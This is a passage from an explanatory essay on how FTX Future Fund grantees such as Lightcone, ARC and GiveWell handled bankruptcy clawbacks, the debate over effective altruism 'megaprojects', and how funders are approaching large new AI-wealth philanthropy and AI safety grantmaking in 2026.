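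In practice, the estate mostly negotiated. An independent examiner appointed by the court found that FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. By the time the examiner reported in 2024, the estate had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to *FTX Examiner Report* by Molly, who worked on Open Philanthropy's legal team. The estate's lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they could bring in. Even so, Molly knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received clawback letters. The Future Fund had made 119 grants of that size, totaling $2 million.

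The terms varied a good deal:

- Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid everything its British and American arms had received from FTX in 2022, a total of $26,786,503. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates*, announced the settlement together with a plan to turn the charity's projects into independent organisations.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment, had spent little of its grant and had other supporters. In ARC's *Funding from FTX*, it promised to set the money aside, and in 2024 it reported returning the grant, less legal and administrative costs.
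- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money.
- GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, repaid $625,000 of a $1.5 million grant that had reached it through another nonprofit. The estate had asked each of the two to repay half, less costs. In return, it agreed not to pursue the charities to which GiveWell had passed the money.

In October 2023 the estate also sought a subpoena for records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received at least $6.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023).

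Some organizations made their repayments with money from other sources. Robinson wrote that Effective Ventures' payment came partly from funds that another donor had agreed to let it use, and Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American arm's share. GiveWell used its own unrestricted funds. Donors with no connection to FTX therefore bore some of the cost of the collapse, using money they might otherwise have spent on similar work.

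The law determined only what grantees could be forced to return. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, by a blogger who had received a grant, also discussed returning money voluntarily. ARC had said it might reconsider returning its grant if FTX's creditors unexpectedly got all their money back. In 2024 the estate announced that it expected to repay customers in full, but based on the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022, which left many of them worse off than if they had kept their coins. ARC returned its grant anyway.

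### How Lightcone settled

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people publish and argue about AI safety research. It received about $4 million in FTX grants during 2022 and spent nearly all of it before the collapse, mainly on the websites and an office in Berkeley for people working on AI safety. The office resembled Ryan Carey's proposal for coworking spaces, which received an honourable mention, but Lightcone had begun work on physical spaces in 2021, before the competition.

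Oliver Habryka had doubts about Bankman-Fried before taking the money. In the discussion beneath the resignation statement, he recalled telling colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty, though nobody he spoke to had expected fraud on this scale. His policy was to accept money even from people he thought immoral, partly because this left more money from funders he trusted for other projects. Another commenter suggested that grantees with such doubts should state them publicly when they accept a grant, so that taking the money does not look like an endorsement. That seems a good rule in hindsight, although few grantees would find it easy to follow.

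By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. It had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, a conference venue. FTX had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively but had not given it a grant for the building. Habryka asked the two largest remaining funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

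Lightcone also didn't answer some of the estate's letters in 2023. Habryka spent months choosing a lawyer, and those he interviewed advised him to wait because it wasn't clear that the estate was ready to settle. He later thought this advice was a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000, which the estate rejected without making a counteroffer.

FTX Trading and Alameda Research sued on 13 May 2024. Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists four defendants, including the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that legally housed Lightcone. Another was a separate corporation, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which according to Habryka had only ever received a $50 deposit. The estate sought about $5 million, including a $1 million deposit that FTX had provided for a property purchase. Habryka said the company handling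 the sale still held that deposit.

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, more than twice what it had offered. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka estimated that the settlement took about half of the FTX money and legal fees another 15%. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation supplied the cash for the settlement, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of whatever his fund later recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million.

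Lightcone also lost Open Philanthropy's support, because Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, had stopped paying for work that involved building the rationalist community around LessWrong. Lightcone cut its annual budget from $8 million to $3 million. It got through 2023 with help from individuals, including $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. When Habryka published *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* in December 2025, Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven and was raising money for 2026.

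Habryka thinks bankruptcy law treats charities badly. A 1998 US law protects many donations by individuals from clawbacks, and he would extend it to companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this would not have saved Lightcone, because the protection does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. The commenter also pointed out that a charity has at least done some good with the money, while the customers got nothing for it. If the law let charities keep recent gifts, an owner who saw bankruptcy coming could give a company's remaining cash to favourite causes. That argument seems strong for large gifts from companies, but it has little bearing on a student who has already lived on a grant for a year.

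### Did the grants do any good?

Pablo Stafforini won an honourable mention for proposing retrospective evaluations of grants. The fund itself was developing a standard method for estimating cost-effectiveness, and it based regrantors' pay partly on whether it later chose to support projects they had started. It also planned to review regranting systematically after a six-month trial, which ended in the autumn, only about six weeks before the collapse.

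When the fund made its judgements in June, it was too early to know much about results. For example, it estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving much extra weight to the regrantors' opinions. This shows that the fund and its regrantors had similar views about what was worth supporting, but both could easily have been wrong.

One reader of the June report suggested better tests. If the fund scored applications, it could later compare projects that scored just above the funding threshold with those just below it. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a difference in what they achieved would mostly reflect the money. The fund could also approve some borderline applications at random. Either way, it would have to find out several years later what the rejected applicants had done.

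The open call would have provided many funded and unfunded applicants to compare. First reviewers gave roughly 340 applications a score of at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported about 60 of them. But the fund had no strict cut-off and spent much of its time debating borderline cases, so the applicants it chose were probably somewhat better to begin with. The collapse made the comparison even harder, because some successful applicants never received all their money and others had to pay it back.

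The evidence about individual grantees is hard to use. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who it thought were doing good work in fields such as AI safety, and asked what had helped them. Lightcone calculated that people had mentioned its projects 6.8 times per million dollars it spent, slightly more than 80,000 Hours and almost twice as many as effective altruism conferences. Habryka called this an abuse of numbers. The survey also covered 2020 to early 2023, so most of what people remembered probably happened before the FTX money arrived.

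It is unclear whether anyone has evaluated the fund's grants as a whole. The estate went through FTX's donations one by one, but only to work out what it could recover. Anyone evaluating the grants now could most easily study organisations that survived, such as SecureBio and Lightcone, and would need a special effort to trace the people who gave up when the money stopped.

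## The case for very large projects, before and after FTX

About six months before the Future Fund opened, Benjamin Todd, then head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, started a debate about scale by arguing that effective altruism had more money than projects able to use it. The fund took up the aim of finding projects that could grow very large, but it found few. The debate has resumed in 2026 with much larger sums at stake.

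### Todd's argument

Most projects in the movement were built to spend up to about $10 million a year. Todd (2021), in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, called for some that could spend $100 million. He compared ten medium-sized projects, which would spend $100 million a year in total, with three large ones, which would spend $300 million. Even if the large projects did a third less good per dollar, they would achieve twice as much in total.

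This works only if the extra $200 million would otherwise sit unused. If donors could find twenty more medium-sized projects of the same quality, those would be better than the three large ones. Todd thought they couldn't, because the movement was short of leaders and good ideas. But GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, could always absorb a great deal of the unused money, so a megaproject had to do more good than cash transfers to be worth funding.

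Todd also expected large projects to train staff and attract attention. He found it striking that the biggest organisations from before 2015, such as GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, were still among the biggest in 2021. A forum user called Kirsten found it less striking that they hadn't reached $100 million a year, arguing in *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (2021) that most charities of this kind can't grow that large.

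### The lists of megaprojects

The day after Todd's thread, Nathan Young asked the Effective Altruism Forum which projects could eventually spend $100 million a year. His question drew 173 comments, according to *Megaprojects*, the forum's index of the subject. Suggestions included taking over American private prisons, replacing the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear policy grants as the foundation left that field, and polling experts in every scientific field. Some would cost far less than $100 million a year. MacArthur's grants came to roughly $20 million a year, and paying 50 experts in each of 20 fields $10,000 a year would cost $10 million. Much the same polling idea later appeared on the Future Fund's list and helped shape Apollo Academic Surveys.

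In December 2021 Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues added a longer list. They suggested founding a university, buying a major newspaper, and buying promising AI companies to steer them towards safety. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million in 2014. They also proposed a think tank as large as the Brookings Institution, which spends over $90 million a year, though they thought a lack of trusted senior people might limit it more than a lack of money. A network to test wastewater for new pathogens at every US port of entry would cost $700 million to set up and the same amount each year to run, so they suggested piloting it in one to three coastal states.

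Their list also included buying a coal mine, which Will MacAskill had suggested at a conference that year. Coal mines and pathogen detection both later appeared on the Future Fund's list, so the fund drew on some of the same ideas.

In January 2022, a forum user called MichaelA warned about the word "megaproject" in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, pointing out that it is defined by how much a project spends, when what matters is how much good the project does.

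### What the open call found

The Future Fund's open call tested whether money and a list of examples would bring such projects forward. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund wanted projects that started only as large as necessary and grew once they had shown results, but staff reported getting few of these. The clearest example they gave was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered scholarships to talented high school students, but its $5 million came through the staff's own grantmaking, not the open call.

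Only 14 of the 69 open-call grants were for $500,000 or more. Across all its programmes, the fund put $109 million of its $132 million into 41 grants of that size. The second-largest grant went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the old organisations Todd had hoped newer ones would overtake. Regrantors had over $100 million to use but had spent only $31 million by mid-June, and more than half of them had made no grants, though they had been working at full strength for only about ten weeks.

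The fund had also hoped to attract technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but did not yet work in the fund's areas of interest. It attracted few of them, and most of the applications it liked were from people already in those areas or in effective altruism.

One commenter objected that three weeks was too short for someone outside the movement, probably with a full-time job, to work out a fundable idea, and that the result should therefore change nobody's mind. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The open call can't show that such founders don't exist, because many of them probably never knew about it. These objections do less to explain why some applicants who heard in time asked for enormous sums at once.

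Personal contact seemed to work better. Regrantors were launching projects with founders the fund had not known, though it was too early to judge their work. The fund also planned to recruit founders itself later in 2022. That would have been a fairer test, but the fund had less than five months left.

### Offices and translations

The prize-winning ideas show why some plans are easier to enlarge than others. Jan Kulveit objected that capable local people were the bottleneck for both Ryan Carey's chain of offices, whose members could work in any of its cities, and the two translation services.

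Kulveit thought such plans confused cause and effect. People notice that successful groups have an office or material in their own language, and then start a project to provide these everywhere. He expected the risk of harm to grow with cultural and geographic distance from the centre, so he thought running a Stanford office from Berkeley would be fine.

Sebastian Schwiecker acknowledged that Covid and poor marketing might partly explain why his Berlin office, at only 200 square metres, had unused space. But he also doubted that central management would save much, because someone would still have to run each office locally. Carey conceded that every office needed competent people to set its culture. He expected to find more of them over time, and thought regular visits between cities would help keep distant offices on course.

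Carey's reply depended on the movement growing, but FTX collapsed six months later. Lightcone closed its Berkeley office in March 2023. Other shared offices have opened since, such as the London Initiative for Safe AI, though that one serves only one field in one city. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to run a large chain of such offices.

Translation has continued at least in Italy, where in January 2023 the national group EA Italy posted an Italian version of a well-known forum article on biosecurity projects. That fits Kulveit's preference for working through existing local groups, though one article is little evidence about translation in general. AI models can now translate such an article for almost nothing, which removes most of the cost that the two entries wanted funded, but the bottleneck Kulveit described remains.

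### A campaign against lead

Rory Fenton's proposal for a campaign against lead exposure has a much larger counterpart today. Fenton wrote that lead exposure kills over a million people a year and that 60% of countries still allowed lead paint. Fenton modeled the campaign on Michael Bloomberg's $1 billion effort against tobacco and imagined spending about $100 million a year, but admitted to having given no thought to how it would work in practice.

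In September 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted $20 million to a new Lead Exposure Action Fund (Open Philanthropy, *LEAF — Lead Exposure Reduction*). Donors including the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures had committed a total of $104 million, which the organisers planned to allocate by the end of 2027 (*Announcing the Lead Exposure Action Fund*). That is about $31 million a year, a little under a third of what Fenton had in mind. By early 2026 the fund had made more than 20 grants totalling over $60 million (Coefficient Giving, *Lead Exposure Action Fund*).

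The money pays for blood tests, tracing lead in spices, paint and cosmetics, and work on regulation and safer battery recycling. In June 2026, *CGD Lead Poisoning Update* (Bonnifield, 2026) invited researchers to apply for a further $5 million from Coefficient Giving and the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

According to the announcement, the idea of a pooled fund came from Lucy Southworth, one of the fund's donors. Her idea has no known link to Fenton or the contest.

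Large spending was easier to justify for lead than for offices. The field had so little money that the new fund's first-year grants more than tripled worldwide philanthropic spending on the problem, according to Coefficient Giving. Governments and existing charities could also do much of the work without first building a local movement. Even so, the fund grew by supporting many organisations, with an average grant of about $3 million. Its record supports spending a lot on a neglected problem, but it is weaker evidence for Todd's view that the movement needed single organisations able to spend $100 million a year.

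### The argument after the collapse

The case against this ambition doesn't depend on the fraud. FTX was a young company in a volatile industry and could have failed without any fraud, yet people left jobs and expanded organisations as if its money would last. When the money disappeared, more people were competing for roughly the same amount of funding as before FTX. Believing that money is plentiful can also lower standards, because turning down a mediocre project starts to seem more wasteful than funding it.

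Dependence on one donor makes such mistakes harder to correct, because people who are afraid of offending the donor are unlikely to offer much honest criticism of the movement's plans. In a discussion of *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025), a commenter who had talked to Bankman-Fried described being afraid to insult him even after the crash, in case he became influential again.

On the other hand, the crime at FTX has no bearing on whether the world needs a campaign against lead or a network to detect pathogens. Some work can't be done well on a small budget, and giving it up because one donor was a criminal would hurt the people it was meant to help. The Future Fund also never really tried funding very large projects. Its average grant was about $500,000, and another commenter in the same discussion estimated that it awarded only $150 million to $200 million in total. If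 the problem was reliance on one donor, the solution is to find more donors, as the lead fund did.

This defence is convincing about the plans themselves. But if the fund never built a megaproject, its record can't show that the idea was good either, and Todd's calculation relied on a surplus, part of which did not exist. The critics are right about how people planned around the money. The planners should have asked what would happen to each project if its main donor left.

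Interest in the subject fell. The forum's index lists 19 posts from the 15 months between Todd's thread and the collapse, but only eight from the years after, the last in April 2025. People may have stopped filing posts there, but the drop is large.

### New money in 2026

The sums under discussion are now far larger than FTX's. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) noted that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI.

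Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, brought wide attention to this money in a May essay. She estimated the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion, according to The Next Web. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich replied that even the wealthy have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, they would give less than $6 billion. Reich thought Ransohoff's figure could also be too low, since donors who expect AI to bring abundance soon have a reason to give quickly.

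People are making Todd's argument again now that new money is expected. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, urged readers to found new charities and grantmaking organisations before the money arrives. One reply was that the best way to build an organisation is to start small, and that new lobbying and animal welfare groups can rarely use millions well in their first two years. Others doubted that the founders would keep their promises, or said that charities they knew were still struggling to raise money.

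Some of the 2021 ideas have also returned. Reich, a critic of large-scale philanthropy, suggested that donors start a university or buy the *Washington Post*. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, objected that student numbers are falling and small experimental colleges are struggling. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a contest much like the Future Fund's, with a prize for essays on how to spend possibly hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI go well. FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* described the contest as aimed at the OpenAI Foundation's problem of turning money into results.

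The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* pointed out that the AI companies have real revenue, whereas FTX turned out to be insolvent. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several donors offers less protection if their fortunes all depend on AI shares. Even Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic, though they have moved that stake into a nonprofit. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows what they will be worth then.

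GiveDirectly has prepared for growth fairly cautiously. Recipients need mobile phones to get their money, so it secured investment in a supply chain that can provide many more phones at about $15 each. This removes an obstacle without committing the charity to a much larger budget.

### How funders look for AI safety projects now

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it has since increased its spending. It has also launched Project Tailwind, announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, to encourage more ambitious new organisations. It mainly lacks staff who can judge proposals and find founders. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. One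 employee might therefore direct as much money as one of Todd's megaprojects would spend, but divide it among dozens or hundreds of recipients.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025, is a useful comparison with the Future Fund's open call. The figures for the Alignment Project's first round come from the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

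| | Future Fund open call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 1,700 | Over 800 |
| Funded | 69 (4%) | 60 (about 7%) |
| Money | $27 million awarded | £27 million available |
| Scope | All the fund's areas of interest | AI alignment research |
| Backers | Mainly Bankman-Fried | Governments, companies and charities |

The institute first cut the applications to 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. The Future Fund had tried to decide most cases within two weeks, and a second stage might have helped it decide the borderline ones.

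The Alignment Project has also had more success with outsiders. Its grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and will apply that work to AI. The open call's one notable success of this kind was a $1.5 million grant for the mathematician Lionel Levine and collaborators to work on alignment at Cornell. Researchers like these can take up a new problem without leaving their universities, whereas the founders the Future Fund hoped for would have had to give up their existing work to start an organisation.
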